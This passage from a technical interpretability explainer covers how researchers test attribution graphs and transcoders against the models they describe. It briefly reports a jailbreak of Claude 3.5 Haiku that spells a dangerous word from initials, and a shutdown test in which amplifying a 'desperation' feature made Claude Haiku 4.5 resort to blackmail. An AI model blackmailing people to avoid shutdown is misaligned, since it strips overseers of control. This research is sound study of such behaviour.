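where the variance weights each token by its original probability. Doubling the change in the logits therefore quadruples the divergence. On logarithmic axes this relationship is a straight line, and the Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a line.

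However, the correlation doesn't depend on the line's slope or height, so it can't show whether a feature with twice the influence has twice the effect. It can also be high when individual predictions are poor. Suppose the influence scores have a standard deviation of one factor of 10, and the typical error is a factor of 3.2, or half as much on the logarithmic scale. The correlation is still

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.89$$

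The Spearman correlation depends only on rank order, not on sizes. If a graph assigns influences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to three pairs, and the measured effects are 1%, 2% and 90%, the Spearman correlation is 1.

Both tests use absolute values, so they ignore direction. A graph with every sign reversed would have the same influence scores and also get 0.72. A stricter test would add up the signed strengths of the paths and count how often the target moved in the predicted direction.

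**The patching window.** As explained earlier, direct effects on targets in the next three layers are guaranteed to match the graph, so much of the agreement for these targets is automatic. The agreement is imperfect because influence also includes indirect paths, which the clamping blocks.

For more distant targets, the window can make the graph look less accurate than it is. A cross-layer feature may also write to layers beyond the window, where the original MLPs may still produce some of those writes after the ablation. A small effect could then mean that the ablation was incomplete. A single correlation for all pairs hides both problems.

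### Making the same change in both models

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model directly with the original. They applied the same perturbation to both models at one token position, with attention frozen. At each later layer, they subtracted the activations of an unperturbed run from those of the perturbed run. This gives the change $u$ in the original model and the change $v$ in the replacement. Any difference between $u$ and $v$ comes from how the two models respond to the perturbation.

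The cosine similarity between $u$ and $v$ measures whether the changes point in the same direction. The normalized squared error also depends on their lengths:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert v-u\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2} = 1 + g^2 - 2gc$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity, and $g$ is the length of $v$ divided by the length of $u$. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. The table shows the error for different values of $g$ when $c = 0.8$.

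| Length of the replacement's change, relative to the original's | Normalized squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (predicts no change) | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.2 |

An error of 0.4 is close to 0.36, the lowest possible at this cosine similarity. The replacement's change was therefore probably between 60% and 100% of the correct length, and most of the error came from its direction. This is approximate because the published figures are averages. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the cosine similarity one layer later was around 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the kind of change and the layer.

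Agreement got worse over further layers. Agreement in direction declined gradually, but errors in magnitude could become very large. An error above 1 is worse than the error from predicting no change.

The replacement can get the direction of a change right but its magnitude badly wrong, because errors in length multiply across layers. Suppose it makes the change 30% too long at every layer without altering its direction. After six layers, the change is 1.3⁶, or about 4.8, times its correct length. The cosine similarity is still 1, but the error is (4.8 − 1)², or more than 14. The replacement's frozen normalization could produce this kind of error.

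Inactive features could switch on in the replacement model during the test, so the error from treating a graph's edges as linear isn't the only cause of the disagreement. A prediction made directly from the edges would also have that error.

Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, but they predicted the magnitude of an intervention's effects less accurately and the direction slightly less accurately. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. Per-layer transcoders had lower squared error one layer after the intervention, but the error of the largest ones then grew slightly faster than that of cross-layer transcoders.

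### Why the case studies could still succeed

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decay seems at odds with their successful case studies. They describe the validation in those studies as "very coarse". They usually changed whole supernodes, checked only the direction of the effects, and used the layer range with the largest effect.

Coarse predictions like these can be right even when detailed ones are wrong. Suppose each feature in a group is predicted to fall by 1 unit, with an error whose standard deviation is 1. A single feature would fall 84% of the time. If the errors are independent, the total for nine features would fall by 9 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so it would fall 99.9% of the time. Similar features probably have similar errors, which makes the benefit of grouping smaller, but a group is still easier to predict than its members.

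The case studies also measured only a few directions that mattered for the answer, while the comparison of the two models covered the whole change. And constrained patching leaves fewer layers where errors can build up. In the Texas-to-California swap on Gemma-2, only the last four MLPs could respond.

These results support using a graph to predict that suppressing one group of features will weaken another a few layers later, but not to predict the size of that effect, such as a 40% reduction, or the response of an individual feature many layers away. Ameisen and colleagues similarly say that a graph would ideally predict the effect of any feature, at any layer, on any other, and that their graphs are far from this.

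### A similar test on image generators

*DifFRACT* reports a related test on FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator that processes the image and the text prompt in separate streams. The researchers ablated 30 source features from each graph, one at a time, in the original model and measured the effects on the other features. They then compared the size of each effect with the corresponding influence in the graph.

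| Stream of the graph's target feature | Median Pearson correlation | Median Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Text | 0.76 | 0.56 |

The Pearson correlations are higher because a few very influential pairs can dominate them. Suppose a graph predicts effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, and the measured effects are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 100. The Pearson correlation is 0.999, but the Spearman correlation is 0 because the graph got the order of the four small effects backwards.

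The image generator showed a similar pattern, especially in the text stream. The graphs predicted the strongest effects well, but among pairs with low or intermediate influence, actual effects could differ tenfold or more at the same predicted value. This is a reason to trust a graph's main paths more than its minor ones. Researchers who base an explanation of a model on many weak edges should test those edges individually.

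The Spearman correlation of 0.69 for images is close to the 0.72 for language models, but the two tests chose features and measured effects differently, so we shouldn't read much into the similarity. Repeating the image test on two other generators, with 80 graphs for each, gave a median Spearman correlation of 0.64 for FLUX.1 dev and 0.57 for SD3.5-medium.

Agreement also changed as the models turned noise into a picture. Between the noisiest and least noisy steps tested, it rose from 0.56 to 0.66 in FLUX.1 dev but fell from 0.68 to 0.50 in SD3.5-medium. A graph's reliability at one step may therefore be a poor guide to its reliability at another.

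### Choosing which features to change

Researchers can also score a graph by whether it helps them choose features that change the model's behavior. *DifFRACT* tests this on objects that the generators tended to draw in red although the prompt requested another color. It strongly reverses one target feature and three companion features, with a steering factor of −80, and compares several ways of choosing the companions across eight prompts with 30 random seeds each.

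A vision-language model judged whether the object took the requested color and whether the intervention destroyed the object. The table covers only the cases where the object was red before the intervention. Each cell gives the percentage with the requested color, then the percentage destroyed.

| How the researchers chose the companions | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | SD3.5-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
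| No companions | 21.6 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 2.4 | 22.2 / 0.0 |
| Activation on the prompt's tokens | 52.3 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 42.2 | 36.4 / 1.0 |
| Contrast with a neutral prompt | 17.1 / 82.0 | 22.9 / 77.1 | 24.2 / 63.6 |
| Active together with the target in other prompts | 72.1 / 18.0 | 62.7 / 31.3 | 41.4 / 57.6 |
| Attribution graph | 79.3 / 13.5 | 81.9 / 7.2 | 65.7 / 33.3 |

The graph gave the best color results in all three models. The most informative comparison is with features that tend to be active with the target, since these are likely to represent related things. In FLUX.1 schnell, the graph's advantage over them was too small to be convincing, but in the other two models it was about 20 percentage points or more. So the graphs contain useful information beyond which features occur together. But the test doesn't show that the models use the paths in the graphs, and a factor of −80 is far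 outside the normal range.

Anthropic's ranking test with Claude Opus 4.7, described earlier, addresses a similar question for language models. Claude had to find the one feature in a group of lookalikes that would change an answer. Anthropic scored it by

$$\text{normalized rank} = \frac{\text{rank of the correct feature} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

Supplementing the example texts with the tokens each feature promotes, a standard way of describing a feature, improved the score only from 0.457 to 0.446 (lower is better). Adding each feature's connections instead improved it much more.

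Even with all the information, the score was only 0.102 better than with the examples alone, which is equivalent to moving the correct feature up by about 0.4 places in a group of five candidates. There were only 10 groups, so moving the correct feature from last to first in one of them would improve the average by about as much. The researchers varied the order of the candidates and repeated each ranking, which reduces the effect of order but doesn't make up for having so few groups. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

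The researchers also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes the test and refuses. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on it, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Of these features, only that one made the model resort to blackmail when amplified. The method succeeded here, but this is one example, and a researcher could have found the same feature by amplifying every candidate.

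### Matching the score to the intervention

A graph can also get a poor score because the researcher tests it with the wrong intervention. An edge measures what a feature contributes compared with an activation of zero, so it predicts the effect of an ablation. Some researchers instead replace a feature's activation with its usual value, which can reverse the ranking:

| Feature | Activation on this prompt | Usual activation | Weight to target | Drop when set to 0 | Drop when set to its usual value |
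|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |

Feature A has the larger edge, and ablating it has the larger effect. But it is almost as active on other prompts, so setting it to its usual value changes little. Both interventions are valid, but the edge predicts only the effect of setting the feature to zero. To predict the effect of setting it to its usual value, the researcher has to multiply the weight by the difference between the feature's usual activation and its activation on this prompt.

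In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how much this matters in a neural network small enough to test every connection. The network is based on the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system and estimates motion in short films. It has 604 classes of connection, each linking one type of cell to another. Dhawan intervened on each class separately in 10 trained versions of the network and measured the effects on two responses to motion.

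Some interventions removed a connection's signal, and others replaced it with the connection's average signal from other films. Dhawan compared the effects with attributions from edge attribution patching, which uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of a change. This method doesn't use transcoders, but like an attribution graph, it uses a linear approximation around one input.

| Attribution built for | Intervention used to test it | Spearman correlation | AUROC |
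|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with the average | Replacement with the average | 0.872 | 0.970 |
| Removal | Replacement with the average | 0.126 | 0.933 |

AUROC is the probability that a connection with one of the 20 largest effects gets a higher score than a connection outside the top 20. It stayed high even when the attribution didn't match the intervention, so the mismatched scores could still be used to find most of the important connections. But they were almost useless for ranking all 604 effects. Measurement noise can't explain the poor ranking, because Dhawan ran every intervention three times and the rankings from those runs had Spearman correlations of at least 0.98.

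Both ways of scoring can therefore be correct and still give opposite impressions of the same attributions. A researcher may not need an exact match to shortlist features for testing, but does need one to predict the sizes of effects. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* reports a related problem for three published language-model circuits, where scores for how well a circuit explains a behavior depend heavily on the details of the ablation.

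Even perfect predictions of each connection's individual effect wouldn't identify a working circuit. Dhawan ranked the connections by their true individual effects, kept the top ones, and removed the rest. The circuit typically needed 320 of the 604 connections to reproduce the model's responses on at least six of eight test films. A high correlation over single ablations doesn't show how connections work together, because each ablation measures only one connection's effect.

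The choice of replacement can also make a circuit look much smaller than it is. When Dhawan replaced the removed signals with their averages from the same film, a search found circuits that passed the test in 16 of 20 cases. These circuits had a median of 4.5 connections, but only 3 of them contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The others passed because the averages contained information about the film.

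## Effects that the graph leaves out

An intervention can produce an unexpected effect, or fail to produce a predicted one, even when every step in the graph is real. The graph leaves out how the model computes its attention patterns, inactive features, anything the transcoder failed to reconstruct, changes in normalization, and how later layers respond to damage. Each omission produces different symptoms and needs a different check. The transcoder may also have learned a mechanism that differs from the model's, but it makes sense to check for omissions first.

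The easiest check is to look for the missing effect in the unpruned graph. If a feature seems to affect the answer but has no connection to it in the pruned graph, pruning may have removed the edge. When Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70, while a milder setting kept 236 nodes and scored 0.87. This score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features still in the graph.

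### Features that change where the model looks

An attention head scores each available token and converts the scores into weights that determine how much it copies from each token. The graph holds these weights fixed, so if a feature affects the answer only by changing a score, the graph has no edge for that effect.

Suppose a head at the end of a multiple-choice question gives the right option an attention score of 4 and a wrong option a score of 1. The attention weights are proportional to $e^4$ and $e^1$, or about 95% and 5%. If the right option carries 10 units of support for the answer "B" and the wrong one carries none, the head delivers 9.5 units. Removing a feature at the last token that supplied 3 of the right option's 4 points makes the scores equal, so the head delivers only 5 units. With attention frozen, it would still deliver 9.5, as the graph implies.

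The typical sign that a graph has left something out is an effect that changes when attention is free to respond. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out a dangerous word from the initials of other words, began to answer the request, and then broke off with a sentence starting "However". In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence promote "However".

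When the researchers set these features to zero and froze attention, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When they let attention respond, the same change made the model keep complying with the request. The frozen result supports the edge to "However", but it does not correctly predict the model's real behavior.

The antonym prompts have the same problem. The features for finding an opposite help turn "small" into "large", but an important part of their effect comes from changing where attention heads attend. Lindsey and colleagues drew this effect on attention as a dotted line because their method doesn't capture it, and they call it a kind of counterexample to their approach. An experiment with frozen attention would block it.

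Attribution graphs don't explain why a model attends where it does, and sometimes that is what determines the answer. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for the answer "B" mostly traces it back to the "B" in the question, which doesn't explain why the model chose that option. The researchers found three features that were active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They suspected that the features directed attention to the right option, but they couldn't test this with the graph.

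### Tracing the attention itself

The July 2025 method of Kamath and colleagues fills this gap by breaking each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. A head computes the score from the residual stream at two positions: the query position, which receives information, and the key position, which the head may copy from. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the two residual streams, the score is

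$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where the matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head. Each residual stream is approximately a sum of features, so the researchers can multiply out the product:

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, and $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the key position. If the query feature had activation 2, the key feature had activation 3 and the weight between them was 0.5, the pair would add 3 to the score. Removing either feature would remove all 3 points, so researchers can test the same interaction by intervening on either feature.

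Researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. This is hard to work out from a transcoder graph because information can pass through a different head at every layer. With 16 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, there are 17⁶, or about 24 million, routes across six layers, without counting the tokens they could pass through.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighboring layers. Each edge can then pass through only one layer of heads, and head $h$ contributes

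$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \alpha_h$$

to the edge from source $s$ to target $t$. The matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$ determine what the head copies, and $\alpha_h$ is the weight it gives to the source's position. The price is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may be harder to interpret or hold only very close to the original prompt.

**Antonyms.** In the French version of the prompt, a small group of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". When the researchers inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, "large" became much less likely and the model began to predict words close in meaning to "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting features for adjectives on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. These results support the connection drawn as a dotted line in the earlier graph.

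In the multiple-choice example, the heads that carried "B" to the answer generally tended to attend to correct answers, especially when the context called for a choice between options. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B, sometimes while adding them to A or C. They changed these features only on the key side of the attention computation. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism.

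Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out the banana's color and then compares it with the one in the question, as they had expected. In both cases, the features involved in judging the statement received strong input from the word "banana", mostly from fairly generic noun features. This input didn't explain why the answers differed.

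The difference was in which attention heads attended to "banana". One set did so when the color matched, and another did so when it didn't. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, attention shifted from the first set to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even at moderate intervention strengths. The same heads seemed to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. A researcher who had tested only the expected step, a feature for the banana's true color, would have seen the prediction fail without learning why.

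The two directions of a test can also need different steering strengths. In this example, changing "No" to "Yes" by steering the matching heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" by steering the mismatching heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several matching heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

Even with this method, a prediction about attention can fail for two reasons. First, several pairs of features may independently make a head attend to the same token. After "Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue" partly because "Mary" features raise attention to the token after "Mary", and partly because features for an aunt's or uncle's name raise attention between tokens that share them. Removing one pair would leave the other. Second, the method explains attention scores, but attention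 weights depend on the differences between scores, so lowering every token's score by 3 wouldn't change the weights.

### Features that are off

A graph shows only active features. This keeps it readable, since the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but inactive features can matter just as much. If one feature keeps another switched off, the second doesn't appear in the graph, so researchers can't use the graph to predict what will happen when they remove the first.

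Lindsey and colleagues found an example while studying why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives made-up answers. Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball", although it had no information about such a person. When a user asked the same question in a conversation, the model responded with an apology and a statement that it couldn't find a sports figure by that name.

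In the graph for the apology, sports features push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user promote this group, so declining seems to be the default. "Unknown name" features also promote the group.

The researchers then asked about Michael Jordan, and the model answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were now inactive or weaker. To find out why, the researchers had to add these features to the graph, and they found that "known answer" and "known entity" features were inhibiting them. An ordinary graph of the word "Basketball" would not have shown this inhibition.

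They tested the circuit on four people:

| Person in the question | Normal response | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Apologizes | Promote "known answer" and "known entity" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes gives uncertain words, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | Activate "unknown name" features | No refusal |
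| Josh Batson, a researcher | Declines to name a paper of his | Activate "known answer" features | Invents a paper |
| Andrej Karpathy, a better-known researcher | Names a famous paper he didn't write | Inhibit "known answer" and "known entity" features strongly | Eventually refuses |

The Batkin result fits the graph well. Once the "can't answer" features are suppressed, the sports features still push the model to name a sport, but nothing specifies which one.

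The Karpathy result is more persuasive because the model made the mistake without any intervention. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognized the name. Inhibiting them made the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features more active, and the model then refused to answer, so the intermediate features and the output both changed as predicted.

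Activating the "unknown name" features for Michael Jordan should have promoted "can't answer" and produced a refusal. The intervention may have failed because the "known answer" features were still active. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 2 and receives 5 from the conversation and −8 from the "known answer" features. Its total input is −3, which is below the threshold, so it stays off.

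| Change | Input to "can't answer" | State |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − 8 = −3 | Off |
| Add 4 through "unknown name" | 5 − 8 + 4 = 1 | Off |
| Halve "known answer" | 5 − 4 = 1 | Off |
| Both | 5 − 4 + 4 = 5 | On |

If this is what happened, doing both at once should produce a refusal at a strength where neither works alone. Measuring the "can't answer" features in the failed experiment would also help. If they stayed off, something was suppressing them. If they switched on and the model still answered "Basketball", the features for Michael Jordan must have outweighed them. It's also possible that the "unknown name" features normally act through attention, or that their label is wrong.

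The interventions generally had to be strong relative to the features' activations on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features and connections they identified capture only part of the mechanism. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* makes this plausible. It describes entity features spread over layers 4 to 10 of another model, so changing only a few of them could leave most of the signal in place. But strong interventions may also have disrupted the model, so the experiments need a control with unrelated features.

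Ameisen and colleagues recommend looking for suppressed features by comparing pairs of similar prompts, such as the ones about Jordan and Batkin, and examining features that are active in at least one of them. They also suggest ablating features one at a time and recording which inactive features switch on. When a prediction has already failed, researchers can find out whether suppression was the cause by holding the newly active features at zero, as in the earlier check for features that counteract an ablation.

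### Computation hidden in the error nodes

Error nodes can make an effect either too small or too large. The normalized reconstruction error was 21.7% for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder and 11.5% for the largest transcoder of the 18-layer model, and errors of this size leave both outcomes possible.

Suppressing features will reduce a target's activation less than expected if error nodes supply most of its input. Suppose a target has an activation of 8, with 3 coming from features and 5 from error nodes. Suppressing every feature that feeds it would leave it at 5. The full graph predicts this, but a simplified diagram without error nodes doesn't, so the researcher should check how much of the target's input comes from error nodes before expecting the target to switch off.

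An effect that is larger than predicted is harder to explain from the graph. The graph holds the errors constant, but in the original model they are part of what the MLPs compute and can change after an intervention. If removing a feature should lower a target from 8 to 5 but the target falls to 2, a change in the errors may account for the extra drop of 3.

Researchers can measure how much of an intervention's effect passes through the error nodes. After the intervention, they run the transcoder on the model's new activations and subtract its reconstruction from the new MLP output, which gives the new error $e'$. They then calculate how much the change from the original error $e$, which is $e' - e$, contributes to the target. To confirm this, they repeat the intervention while holding the error at $e$. If the unexpected part of the effect disappears, it came through the error nodes. These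 tests don't show whether the transcoder lacks a feature or just responds to the change differently from the MLP, since both would alter the error.

A better transcoder may turn the hidden part into features that researchers can study. For the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report that 61% of the influence from input to output ran entirely through features when they used a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% when they used per-layer transcoders. A prediction from the per-layer graph would have been much more exposed to errors.

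Filling one gap in a graph can also reveal another. After Kamath and colleagues explained how the model finds the right option in the World War II question, they wanted to know how it recognizes that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" features seemed to combine information about 1945 and the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens, so the researchers couldn't trace the mechanism further.

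### Normalization that adjusts

Removing a feature can lower the normalization divisor, which enlarges whatever remains. This partly offsets the loss, but it also changes features outside the path being tested. If the divisor falls from 50 to 45, an unrelated feature's pre-activation would rise from 6 to about 6.7, even though the graph has no edge to it from the removed feature.

When frozen normalization is the problem, many unrelated features change by roughly the same proportion, or effects have the right direction but the wrong size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it caused the errors in size they found when they compared the local replacement model with the original.

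To test this, a researcher could record the divisors in the original model after the intervention and substitute them for the old ones in the replacement model. If the sizes then agree, normalization caused the mismatch. If they still disagree, the researcher has to look for another cause, such as transcoder errors that build up from layer to layer.

### Later layers that make up for the loss

Later parts of the model can also compensate for what was removed by changing their outputs. Studies of this self-repair in 2023 and 2024 mainly removed attention heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that the repair was usually incomplete and varied considerably between prompts.

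*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) divides the connections in a circuit into types that include AND gates, which need all their inputs, and OR gates, which need only one. OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary. Removing just one input to an OR gate changes little because each remaining input is enough by itself.

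Attention heads may act as backups too. Kamath and colleagues call this the "hydra head" effect and suspect that it explains the compensation in their "Aunt Sally" experiment.

To see how much compensation there was, a researcher can compare the direct contribution that was removed, $D$, with the drop in the logit that followed, $T$:

$$\text{compensation} = 1 - \frac{T}{D}$$

If a component directly contributed 2 logits to the answer and removing it lowers the answer's logit by only 0.8, the model made up for 60% of the loss. The researcher can then compare what every later component contributed before and after the removal. If some of them now contribute more, the researcher can hold them at their original values and repeat the ablation. The answer's logit should then fall by the full 2.

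This comparison also distinguishes a backup from a parallel path. A backup contributes more once the first path is ablated, while a parallel path's contribution stays the same. The model may keep its answer after the ablation in both cases, but only a backup would make the logit fall by less than the direct contribution that was removed.

### From symptom to experiment

It isn't clear how often these omissions make a prediction wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in their graphs, the example plots contained relatively few feature pairs with a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect. That is encouraging for the effects they measured. But the test couldn't detect effects that depend on changes in attention, because they kept attention frozen, or effects on features that were initially inactive, because they measured each target as a fraction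 of its original activation.

Several causes can also occur together, so after correcting for one, the researcher should check how much of the mismatch remains before accepting that cause as the explanation.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A feature affects a target without any visible connection to it | Pruning removed the edge | Look for the edge in the unpruned graph |
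| The effect appears or changes direction when attention can respond | The feature changes where heads attend | Change the feature only in the calculation of attention scores |
| A feature missing from the graph switches on | The intervention removed something that suppressed it | Hold the new feature at zero and repeat |
| A target stays active after the features feeding it are suppressed | Error nodes supply the rest of its input | Measure their share, then redraw the graph with a better transcoder |
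| With attention frozen, a target changes more than its features can explain | The transcoder's errors changed | Hold the errors at their original values and repeat |
| Many unrelated features change by about the same proportion | Normalization adjusted | Repeat with the normalization factors frozen |
| The answer falls by less than the contribution removed, and later components contribute more | Later layers compensated | Hold those components at their original values and repeat |
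| The mismatch survives all these checks | The transcoder may use a different mechanism | Make the same change in both models and compare their responses layer by layer |

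## Transcoders that match activations by a different mechanism

When a prediction fails even after a researcher has accounted for attention, inactive features, reconstruction errors and normalization, the transcoder may have learned to produce the MLPs' outputs by a different computation from the model's. Even a reconstruction error of zero wouldn't rule this out, because the training objective doesn't depend on how the model computed the outputs.

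*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, traces the problem to the switch from sparse autoencoders to transcoders in 2024. A sparse autoencoder only describes what a model's activations contain, so its description is valid if the features are understandable and add up to the activations. A transcoder also describes how the model gets from an input to an output. That description can be wrong even when every output is right, just as different sorting algorithms can return the same sorted list.

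Transcoders have limited room to compute things differently from the model, because they have to match it after every MLP and have only one nonlinear step in which to do so. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same program. But his toy model shows that a transcoder can still use a different mechanism within a single layer.

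### Memorizing a repeated input

The "original model" in Olah's example takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so two features per entry solve the problem exactly. Olah trained a transcoder on lists in which each entry was either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1, and it learned almost exactly this solution.

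He then made a single list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear again and again. When $p$ made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that detects $p$ and outputs $p$:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

This feature comes from something the transcoder memorized. The original model processes $p$ like any other list, so nothing in it corresponds to the feature.

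The cause was repetition combined with the penalty on active features. On $p$, the correct solution needs three active features, but the memorized solution needs only one. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, memorization depended on the product of the two. Real language models probably memorize some of their training text, so a feature for a repeated passage may be correct, which makes the mistake hard to recognize from the feature alone.

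Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and no other feature is active near $p$. The table shows the first three outputs as the first input falls.

| First three inputs | Original model | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The transcoder has no error on $p$, but an attribution graph based on it would show all three inputs contributing to every output. Changing a single input exposes the mistake, because only the matching output changes in the original model.

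Ablating the memorized feature would not expose the mistake, because the ablation subtracts (1, 1, 1) from the original model's output, and the outputs fall just as the graph implies. To find this kind of mistake, a researcher has to change the feature's inputs and run the original MLP on them.

The Jacobian, the matrix of slopes $\partial y_i/\partial x_j$, contains the results of all such small changes at once. For the first three entries near $p$, the Jacobians are

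$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each off-diagonal 1 is an effect that doesn't exist in the original model.

### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also misrepresent the model's mechanism, because a single feature can write to many layers. Suppose a model uses A to compute B in one layer and B to compute C in a later one. In a CLT, the feature for A can write both B and C directly. The CLT's outputs will be right at every layer, but the graph will show A causing C without B. Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the usual training objective encourages this.

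They built a two-layer model by hand, so they knew the correct circuit. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and the second computes

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

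If both pairs differ, one neuron in each pair equals 1, so $i = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If only one pair differs, $i = 0$.

A CLT and a pair of per-layer transcoders, trained on all 16 possible inputs, both reconstructed the model's outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer read only e, f, g and h, as the real second layer does. With enough pressure toward sparsity, the CLT never activated any second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's output directly.

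The usual way of testing a graph would not catch this. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the original model has $e = g = i = 1$. A CLT feature for this combination writes e and g at the first layer and i at the second. If a researcher removes only the first-layer writes, the original second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$, so i drops to 0, as the CLT's graph implies it should when the feature is removed. The test therefore confirms the prediction even though the graph omits half of the circuit.

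Removing e alone makes the original model compute $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$, but in the CLT's graph i doesn't depend on e and should stay at 1. Lange and colleagues confirmed that cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the model.

**Why training favors the shortcut.** The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end:

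$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Four vectors of length 1 have a joint length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$. If $c\,a = 1$, four features that each write one of these vectors incur a total penalty of $4\tanh(1) \approx 3.05$, while one feature that writes all four incurs a penalty of $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$. Some CLTs instead allow a fixed number of active features and ignore the lengths, so the additional writes add no penalty.

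A shallow lookup table usually needs far more features than the real circuit. Lange and colleagues accept this in principle, and it limits how much we can infer from their example. With two pairs of inputs, only four combinations make the answer true, but with ten pairs there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The CLT would need a feature for each, while the real circuit would need 20 neurons in its first layer and one in its second. A CLT may therefore skip steps mainly where few combinations matter or where some combinations are very common, as in memorized text.

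### Does it matter if the outputs are right?

Commenters on the post questioned whether the CLT's solution is a problem. One asked for inputs on which the CLT and the model give different answers, and suggested trying numbers other than 1 and −1.

It isn't hard to see how such a difference could arise. Four features of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3)$, one for each choice of signs, add up to the right answer on all 16 training inputs. But for a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the original model has $e = 2$ and therefore $i = 1$, while all four shortcut features are at 0. (The CLT that the researchers trained had a more complicated table, so this is only an illustration.)

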